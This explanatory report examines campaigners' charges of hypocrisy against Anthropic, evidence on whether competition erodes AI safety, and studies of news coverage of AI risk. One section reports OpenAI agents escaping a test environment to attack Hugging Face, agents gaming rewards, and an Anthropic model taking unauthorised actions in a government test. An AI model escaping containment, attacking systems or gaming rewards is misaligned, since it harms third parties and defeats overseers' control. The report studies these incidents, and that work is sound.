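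Carson's and Greer's arguments both depend on the executives' warnings being at least partly true, but the charge of hypocrisy doesn't. If recursive self-improvement is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, the company is knowingly endangering everybody, and if it isn't, the company has misled people to look responsible. People who think the danger is imaginary can therefore sign alongside people who expect human extinction.

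The signers include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and three leaders of PauseAI organisations. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI threatens human survival. Three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed too. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

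In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said it had "joined a rare coalition of prominent figures" in signing, but six days later it said in its newsletter that it had led the effort. Some of the signers also have business interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival developer, and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on the openly available models that Anthropic regards more warily. These interests do not make the accusation false, but anyone who discounts executives' statements for self-interest should treat it the same way.

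The statement is also hard to reconcile with the race argument. Under the center's own 2023 account of competitive pressure, a company that fears the technology and builds it anyway is behaving as the theory predicts, and calling it a hypocrite blames the firm rather than its situation. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) calls the company's position "impossible". Tegmark, by contrast, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Four months earlier, his institute had graded Anthropic the safest company in its index. The two judgments are compatible, because the index compared safety practices and Tegmark was objecting to a gap between words and conduct.

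Soares has the best answer to this difficulty. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building a dangerous technology because others would build it worse has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. He does not claim to know whether building it is moral. By this standard, a trapped company could answer the charge of hypocrisy, but it would have to use its influence to get binding rules for everyone, itself included.

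In September, Anthropic had answered a similar accusation from Coxon, that it was "gambling with our lives". It said that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about both the benefits and the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Amodei defends the company more fully in his essay, arguing that if careful developers stay out, the world loses the benefits or authoritarian powers get the technology. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially. He calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

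Amodei was less persuasive about Coxon. According to So8res, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, and Amodei replied that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic. Coxon rejected that reading almost immediately. The argument also spread beyond the company and its old opponents. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic's bitter split with the safety movement that helped create it.

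### Quotations checked against their sources

Few of these texts invent anything. The trouble comes from small changes in wording, which are easy to find when the originals are online.

| Original | Repeated as | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*: society "may need the option to buy time" | Axios, headline: "momentum grows for safety slowdown" | Support for having an option looks like support for using it |
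| Amodei: "pacing does not mean halting model training" | Fight for the Future: company heads are calling for a "pause" | A slower pace became a stop |
| Amodei: "Left unchecked, it could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" | Future of Life Institute: the same sentence without "Left unchecked" | The condition disappeared |
| Hubinger: a risk above 10 percent within a decade, but today's models are low risk | Future of Life Institute: the 10 percent alone | The reassurance about present models disappeared |
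| *The MisAnthropic Statement*: "we must reject its reckless attempt to amass power" | Future of Life Institute: "We must curb Anthropic's political influence" | The quoted words are not in the published statement |
| Carson: incident reporting "needs to be mandatory, not voluntary" | Fortune's summary of his article: reporting is already "totally mandatory" | The meaning reversed |

The Fortune line is presumably an editor's mistake, and the Future of Life Institute may have copied its version of the November statement from an earlier draft. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* includes Hubinger's clarification that his worry is about future AI that repeatedly improves itself. That clarification would have helped the institute's readers, who were deciding what to think of a company that sells today's models.

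The missing "Left unchecked" matters less than it might seem, because the institute kept the more damaging end of the sentence, where Amodei says that companies should pursue self-improvement very carefully, "if at all". The institute has weaker support for its claim that Anthropic "has spent years telling the world to slow down". It cites a 2023 document in which the company warned about the dangers of rapid progress, which is not the same as asking for a slowdown. Amodei writes that slowing AI "made little sense back then", since the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His change of mind was recent, and the institute weakens its case for hypocrisy by dating the change earlier.

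Reporters and campaigners mostly recognised that the July letter asked for a way to slow AI development, not for a slowdown now. Stan told readers that it was not a call to stop. Fortune's headline used the phrase "AI slowdown plan", but Nolan added "if it ever becomes necessary" in the first sentence. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford said he didn't think anyone wanted to stop AI now, though he also said the letter almost read as a call for help. Soares, who does want development to stop, also recognised that the request was modest, and criticised the signers for writing that society "may need" more time, as Mowshowitz records.

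The distinction became harder to keep in September, when Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace. It was now fair to say they wanted a "slowdown", but not a "pause". Fight for the Future still put "pause" in quotation marks, as if the executives had used the word. This mistake hurts campaigners. If lawmakers believe the companies have already asked for a pause, a campaign for one looks redundant, and a company that keeps training models can truthfully say it never promised to stop.

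### Is the alarm self-serving?

Some critics think the warnings are advertising. A product that might take over the world sounds like a product worth owning shares in, and a company that worries about it in public sounds like the right company to build it. Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei, from January 2026, read partly as "a positioning statement". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, and that its narrowing of the pause pledge in February was "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". (The signers of the November statement wrote that Anthropic had weakened its pledges "quietly", which is hard to square with a strategic announcement.)

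Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Anthropic of "safety washing". In *Anthropic delenda est*, she objects more to the reassurance that comes with the company's warnings than to the warnings themselves. She says Anthropic has spread the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it, and that nobody knows this to be true.

Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that favour it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei was arguing for an end to open source and for leaving "enormous technological and economic power" in Anthropic's hands, Berkowitz reported. The requests that came with the essay give this suspicion some support. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and other adversaries, which would hold back foreign competitors. She also called for a national law requiring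 tests of frontier models, with the power to block unsafe ones. Large companies that already run such tests could meet that requirement more easily than newcomers. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

Campaigners usually reply that people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Hinton and Bengio, for example, signed the 2023 statement as academics. Their reply addresses the suspicion that companies invented the danger, but it helps less with claims about a particular unreleased model, because outside scientists often depend on the companies for what they know about it.

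Warnings from departing staff are harder to explain as advertising. Coxon criticised Anthropic as it was preparing to sell shares, in terms that a marketing department would not choose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure behind the right-to-warn letter, had left OpenAI without signing a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose his vested shares as a result. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take them. People who leave may have other motives, including grievances and ambitions, but they are unlikely to be trying to sell the company's products.

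Campaigners also point out that companies have opposed some of the rules they supposedly want. OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024, and Anthropic withheld its support until legislators had removed key provisions. This is evidence against the claim that executives raise the alarm simply to get regulation, though they could still want regulation on their own terms.

Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language. He said it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's essay were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this explanation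 and finds it inadequate. He judges the bill stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he does not consider it clearly better than no bill.

A month after Amodei told the world that it must slow down, his company was circulating a bill that left out much of his plan. That looks bad by Soares's test, though a month is a short time to draft a law on something nobody has tried. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also credits the company with bold stands that hurt it considerably, which is evidence against a purely cynical account.

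The timing of executives' warnings does not show whether they are sincere or marketing. Executives would warn most loudly when they needed investors if they were marketing, or when their models became more dangerous if they were sincere. Both explanations fit autumn 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares and AI agents had just broken into another company's systems.

### What a statement against interest can prove

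American courts normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they make an exception for some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would not make them without believing them. Campaigners rely on the same intuition when they quote developers. A damaging statement suggests that the speaker is sincere, but the speaker may still be wrong. The reasoning also applies only if the statement really was damaging.

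By that standard, the 2023 statement is weak evidence. The heads of three leading AI companies signed it together, so none lost ground to its rivals, and signing didn't oblige them to do anything. The statement was still useful to campaigners because it showed that respectable people were willing to sign a warning about extinction.

The July letter's sentence about competitive pressure is the most relevant to the race argument, and the signers are in a position to know because they work under that pressure. But the admission is also convenient, because a company can't fairly be blamed for going fast if it is unable to slow down alone. Gebru and her colleagues had objected in 2023 to treating the race as something that happens to companies rather than something they choose. An employee's account of a particular test that managers cut short to beat a rival would be better evidence, because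 it wouldn't make anyone at the company look good.

Hubinger's remarks come closer to that. The Rundown AI reported that, besides estimating the risk, he thought it unclear whether Anthropic would manage to solve alignment, despite its best efforts. He leads research on that problem at Anthropic, whose reputation depends on solving it, so he had the knowledge to judge and a reason to keep quiet. His 10 percent estimate deserves less weight because it is a personal guess about an unprecedented event and could be wrong even if he sincerely believes it.

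The filing for Anthropic's share sale calls for a different sort of caution. The Future of Life Institute cites it as evidence that Claude writes over 90 percent of the company's code and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. A company that misleads investors risks being sued, which makes the filing more reliable than a blog post. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders who have read a warning will find it harder to complain later. So although the filing is good evidence of how much code Claude writes, it is rather poor evidence of how worried Anthropic's directors are.

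## Models, experiments and company records on whether competition reduces safety

Executives and employees who say competitive pressure makes them less careful could be sincere and still be wrong. Nobody can test this by rerunning the AI industry without rivals, so researchers have built models of what rational competitors would do and run experiments in which people act out a race for small sums of money. Companies' policies and conduct are more direct evidence, but it is hard to separate the effect of competition from the many other pressures on a company.

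### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave the race argument an early mathematical form. They model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI and assume that coming first is a very large advantage.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

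A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is high, the most capable team usually wins regardless of the precautions it takes.

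The solution to the model is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. For example, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with *µ* = 1.5, who know neither their own capability nor the other's, might both start out completely safe. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. A win is worth 1 more to the team than a loss, so its expected gain is also about 0.0067. But the team also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains more than it loses by cutting safety, and its rival has the same incentive.

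As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At *s* = 0.75, the gain from another small cut has shrunk to 0.005, the same as the loss, so both teams stop there, with a 25 percent chance of disaster. If both had stayed completely safe, each would still have had an even chance of winning, with no risk of disaster. For any number of teams *n*, the safety level at which they stop is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

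The teams behave differently when they know more. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, since they have to make up ground. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. A leader far ahead can afford to be completely safe, and one that is level with its rival takes no precautions. The formulas in the report give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1.5:

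| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Less hostility always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At *µ* = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

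The researchers were surprised to find that risk is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. When hostility is high, risk is greatest if every team knows how far the others have got. This is awkward for campaigners who want AI companies to be more open, although the model concerns knowledge of capability, not of precautions. Teams in the model cannot check one another's safety work, which an agreement to slow down would require. The paper recommends building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims.

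The model cannot show that competition makes real companies less safe, because it assumes that precautions slow them down. It also leaves out customers who might leave a careless firm, courts, regulators, and small accidents that everyone could learn from. Nobody knows the value of *µ* for AI, so the percentages illustrate how the risk changes and are not forecasts.

### Paying people to race

People may not behave like the teams in a model. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after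 which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won a prize worth £2.

Only the winner of the race risked a "setback", which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

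Before collecting any data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both versions. The data also didn't support a second registered prediction, that people who like gambling would choose Unsafe more often.

The researchers then added the 10 percent version, in which participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This suggests that people respond to risk when the difference is large enough. However, the researchers ran the three versions at different times and did not randomly assign participants to them. More than two-thirds of the participants in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with less than a quarter in the 60 percent version.

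When the data did not support their main predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions of 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The link was weaker in the type of analysis they had preregistered, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

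The evidence is weaker for the finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than those who were ahead, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with leaders more likely to choose it again.

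The rules also gave people who were behind a good reason to choose Unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so someone almost certain to lose could collect the higher payments at little risk. A real company that trails its rivals still faces that risk, because its model can do damage even if it isn't the best on the market.

A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival. Testing whether competition makes people less careful would have required a comparison group who faced the same payments and risks alone. The researchers acknowledge that they kept the competition constant, yet they conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for that view, gave Han funding for the research. To their credit, the researchers plainly reported that their predictions had failed.

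Like the paid participants, executives watch a rival and decide how much risk to take, so it is plausible that they also become reckless when a rival does. But the participants had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake, with no colleagues, customers or regulator to restrain them. They could also harm only themselves, whereas a company can impose much of the risk on other people. Some of these differences would make a company more careful than a participant and others less careful, so the 56 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often companies cut corners.

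### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies cite competition in their safety policies as a reason for doing less on safety. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. It set out stricter safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put them in place in time.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included an exception from the start. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent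 protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the pause commitment. Williams and Freund summarise its main justification as the collective action problem that campaigners describe. Anthropic added that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model to the recommendations.

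Anthropic's change is the most direct documentary evidence for the race argument, because the company weakened a safety promise and gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason. But the promise was about what it would do in the future. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, and promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor that finds more effective ones at a similar cost. Even before the change, they doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

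In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed competition, but also a political climate hostile to regulation and tests that could not establish whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which ruled out a strong case that they were safe but did not prove them dangerous. Anthropic also cited a RAND report, according to which the highest level of security is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies, an obstacle that even a company with no competitors would face.

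People who had relied on Anthropic's promise disagreed about how binding it had been. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but he accepted that readers could easily have thought otherwise. A critic replied in a comment on it that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called that explanation an oversimplification but not wrong.

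The history of these policies also shows competition encouraging safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes such imitation partly to competition for staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures, and he accepts that commercial competition can also lower standards.

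Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments, as Williams and Freund feared when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that by July OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some of the companies had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. The index does not establish which company moved first, so the companies may have imitated one another or responded to the same pressures.

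### Companies that slowed down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their training, although the race argument in its simplest form predicts that no company will slow down by itself. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents involving its own systems, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Shortly before these pauses, in June 2026, Anthropic had said that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

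These pauses followed embarrassing accidents, and the companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had commercial reasons to look careful. Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is a better test because, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted it. The company delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company also began moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

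Reporters disagreed about what Anthropic had stopped. Nolan wrote that it had pushed back training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in general release. The difference matters for the race argument because a company that only holds back a release can still use the finished model to build the next one, so it loses sales but doesn't necessarily fall behind technically.

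Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. If investors believed that a six-week delay would make the company lose its place, they should have sold. However, rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, and investors may have bought for that reason. One morning's trading is also weak evidence of whether customers will wait.

The delay shows that a leading company can exercise some caution without an agreement, but not how much. In the same essay, Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build its successor. Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days by itself. A company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it chooses. After the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that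 the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

### An advocate's report card

The AI Safety Index tries to compare nine companies across all their safety work, whereas policies and pauses come from a few companies at particular moments. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from published material and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven reviewers then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators on topics such as risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very powerful AI.

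| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies' grades fell and one rose. Letter grades exaggerate some of these changes. OpenAI missed the 2.3 boundary for a C+ by 0.02 points. The overall scores are averages of the reviewers' judgments, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether one harsh reviewer moved a company down a grade.

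The institute also has a stake in the result, because it campaigns for rules that poor grades would seem to justify. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in a December 2025 interview carried by Magzter that the lack of regulation puts AI companies in "a race to the bottom". The index's stated purpose is to create reputational pressure that counteracts competition. The reviewers are independent of the companies, but not all of them are neutral about policy. They include Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and founded the organisation Evitable. The reviewers have relevant expertise, and the institute publishes the evidence they used, so sceptical readers can at least check the facts behind the grades.

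Even a perfectly neutral index would not show that competition causes poor safety. The three companies with the best models also have the three best grades, and the companies behind them score lower. This could be because falling behind makes developers careless, or equally because large, rich companies can pay for safety teams and for staff to document what they do. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow companies over several years and see whether their practices get worse as a rival catches up.

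### The July 2026 incident

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not know the agents had escaped from their test environment until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

California sued OpenAI in November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI's containment and monitoring were weak.

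In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), the state also explains the weakness, calling the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This is close to the race argument but not the same, since a company without rivals might also hurry to please investors or because its managers are ambitious or overconfident.

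OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The labs might share the problem because they all compete or because they all train their models in much the same way, and OpenAI's reply is compatible with either explanation.

Some evidence supports the technical explanation. Both OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may learn to cheat to get it. Redwood Research, which examined OpenAI's incident from outside the company, described agents pursuing a high score rather than a long-term scheme. One of Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions that summer in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no products to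 sell. Competition for customers cannot easily explain why that test failed to contain the model, though it might have affected how Anthropic trained the model.

OpenAI's later actions are more suggestive. By early September it had introduced monitoring meant to alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the work automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. OpenAI did this within weeks, so it could probably have done much of it before July. It may have delayed the work to keep up with its rivals, or it may not have expected the agents to escape. Budgets, test schedules and internal messages from the spring of 2026 could show which, and the lawsuit may reveal some of them.

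## Studies of news coverage

Most people who encounter warnings about the AI race will do so in the news. Researchers have counted who is quoted in stories about AI and which dangers reporters mention, and have tracked how coverage changes over time. Few of them set out to study advocacy groups, but their results help show whether reporters quote campaigners or mostly executives, which race the press describes, and whether attention lasts beyond the day an open letter is published.

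### How a content analysis works

Researchers choose news outlets and dates, collect the articles that match a search term, and usually discard those that mention AI only in passing. They write a codebook, a list of questions with fixed answers, and readers called coders answer the questions for each article. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI published between July 2021 and June 2022 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. They recorded 40 features, such as whether an article stressed benefits or costs and whom it cited.

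If coders read the same article differently, the totals depend on who read it. Researchers therefore give several coders the same articles and measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. They divide the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from chance, then subtract the result from 1. If two coders disagree on 10 percent of articles, and random answers would make them disagree on 50 percent, alpha is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. The students generally scored above 0.8, which is good by the standards of the field.

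People cannot read tens of thousands of articles, so some teams now use a language model to classify them. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) had two people sort 1,060 descriptions of harm into categories, and the two agreed closely (alpha of 0.97). OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the same task, agreed with them much less often. The researchers kept only the six broad categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases that people had found. They therefore dropped "Structure & Power", the category that would presumably include complaints about the concentration of corporate power.

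The choice of outlets can affect a study's results as much as the way articles are coded. Allaham and his co-authors could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages, so their results describe free news outlets better than subscription ones. The three American dailies have the opposite bias, since they reach politicians and executives more than the general public.

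### Who gets quoted

García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, collected 2,705 texts that mentioned AI in six Spanish newspapers between December 2022 and November 2023. They searched them for the word "risk" and classified the people behind each warning or reassurance. Of the 850 voices they classified, only 32 came from non-governmental organisations.

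In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied Swedish newspaper opinion articles, which campaigners can write themselves instead of relying on reporters. They found 74 articles published between 2000 and October 2023 that were really about AI.

| Study | What the percentages describe | Campaigners or non-profits | Companies | Academics and independent experts | Politicians and officials |
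|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| García-Orosa and colleagues, Spain, 2022–23 | 850 voices on AI risk | 4% | 22% | 16% | 26% |
| Vicsek and colleagues, United States, 2021–22 | 208 articles, each of which may cite several groups | 4% | 75% | 64% | 17% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, Sweden, 2000–23 | 74 opinion articles, by author | 14% | 20% | 42% | 19% |

The rows use different units, so readers can compare groups only within a row. Campaigners come last among these four groups in each country. Even in Sweden, where they do best, they wrote only 10 articles in more than two decades.

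These figures probably understate the campaigners' presence, because many of them have another job title. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, for example, is also a physics professor at MIT. Bruinsma and colleagues themselves introduce him as a "vocal academic" who took the initiative for the pause letter. A researcher classifying the sources in a news story that calls him an MIT professor is likely to count him as an academic. Computer scientists who sign open letters are likely to be counted the same way, so a campaign can supply most of a newspaper's experts and hardly appear in the count of campaign groups.

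Articles that cite critics are more critical. In the American sample, seven of the eight articles that cited an activist stressed the drawbacks of AI. Articles stressed benefits 71 percent of the time when everyone they cited had a stake in the AI product discussed, and 12 percent of the time when nobody did. But a reporter already writing a critical story will look for critics to quote, so these numbers do not show that quoting a campaigner changes the story.

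All three samples end by November 2023. Journalists may have turned to campaigners more often since then, as Fortune did for its story on the July 2026 employees' statement.

### Which dangers the press reports

For their international study, Allaham and colleagues gathered English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 articles, from 27 countries, that described a harm or risk from AI. About half (50.6 percent) raised what the researchers call societal risks, mainly economic damage and political deception. A third raised legal risks and threats to rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks, which include human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental risks in 1.9 percent.

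The 7.2 percent is a share of the articles about harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of the 42,853 AI-related articles that the researchers managed to download. Existential risk, the concern of most campaign groups in the first family, was thus a small part of newspaper coverage of AI. Africa had the lowest share of articles on existential risk, while Europe and the Middle East had the highest, at 9 percent.

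*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It then divided the American outlets by political bias, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets.

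Among the American outlets, 43 percent of right-wing articles about AI's harms dealt with malicious use, and these often accused the government or the left of using AI to suppress conservative speech. Left-wing outlets worried about AI that spreads far-right propaganda or denies mortgages to people of colour. When reporting on unsafe AI systems, left-wing outlets tended to describe systems that work badly, such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily, while right-wing outlets tended to describe systems so capable that they could escape control or wipe out humanity.

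The right may therefore be more receptive to campaigners who warn about superintelligence than the movement's academic image suggests. The evidence is thin, though, because only about 6 percent of the American articles came from right-wing outlets, and the researchers based the contrast over unsafe systems on examples they chose rather than on a count.

### Which race the press describes

None of these studies counts how often reporters describe a race between companies and how often they describe one between the United States and China. The six-country study came close by using the AI Risk Repository, MIT's catalogue of AI risks. The repository's "competitive dynamics" subcategory covers developers or states that rush out unsafe systems to win, so it does not separate the two races. Allaham and colleagues included the subcategories in their instructions to the language model but published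 results only for seven broad categories, which put competitive dynamics in the same total as unemployment, inequality and pollution.

Other researchers have mapped the public debate about AI without giving competition a place of its own. Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, propose four main narratives:

- AI could soon exceed human control and cause a catastrophe.
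- Society should develop AI as fast as possible, because the benefits are huge and the existential risks close to zero.
- Present harms such as deepfake pornography are real, and talk of extinction distracts from them.
- Both kinds of risk matter, and governments can deal with them together.

The four narratives match the campaigners' disputes well. The first and third correspond to the two sides that fought over the pause letter, and the fourth to the joint statement at the British summit. But the race argument is about developers' reasons for taking risks rather than the risks themselves, so it could appear in three of the four narratives or in none. The researchers also give no figures for how common each narrative is.

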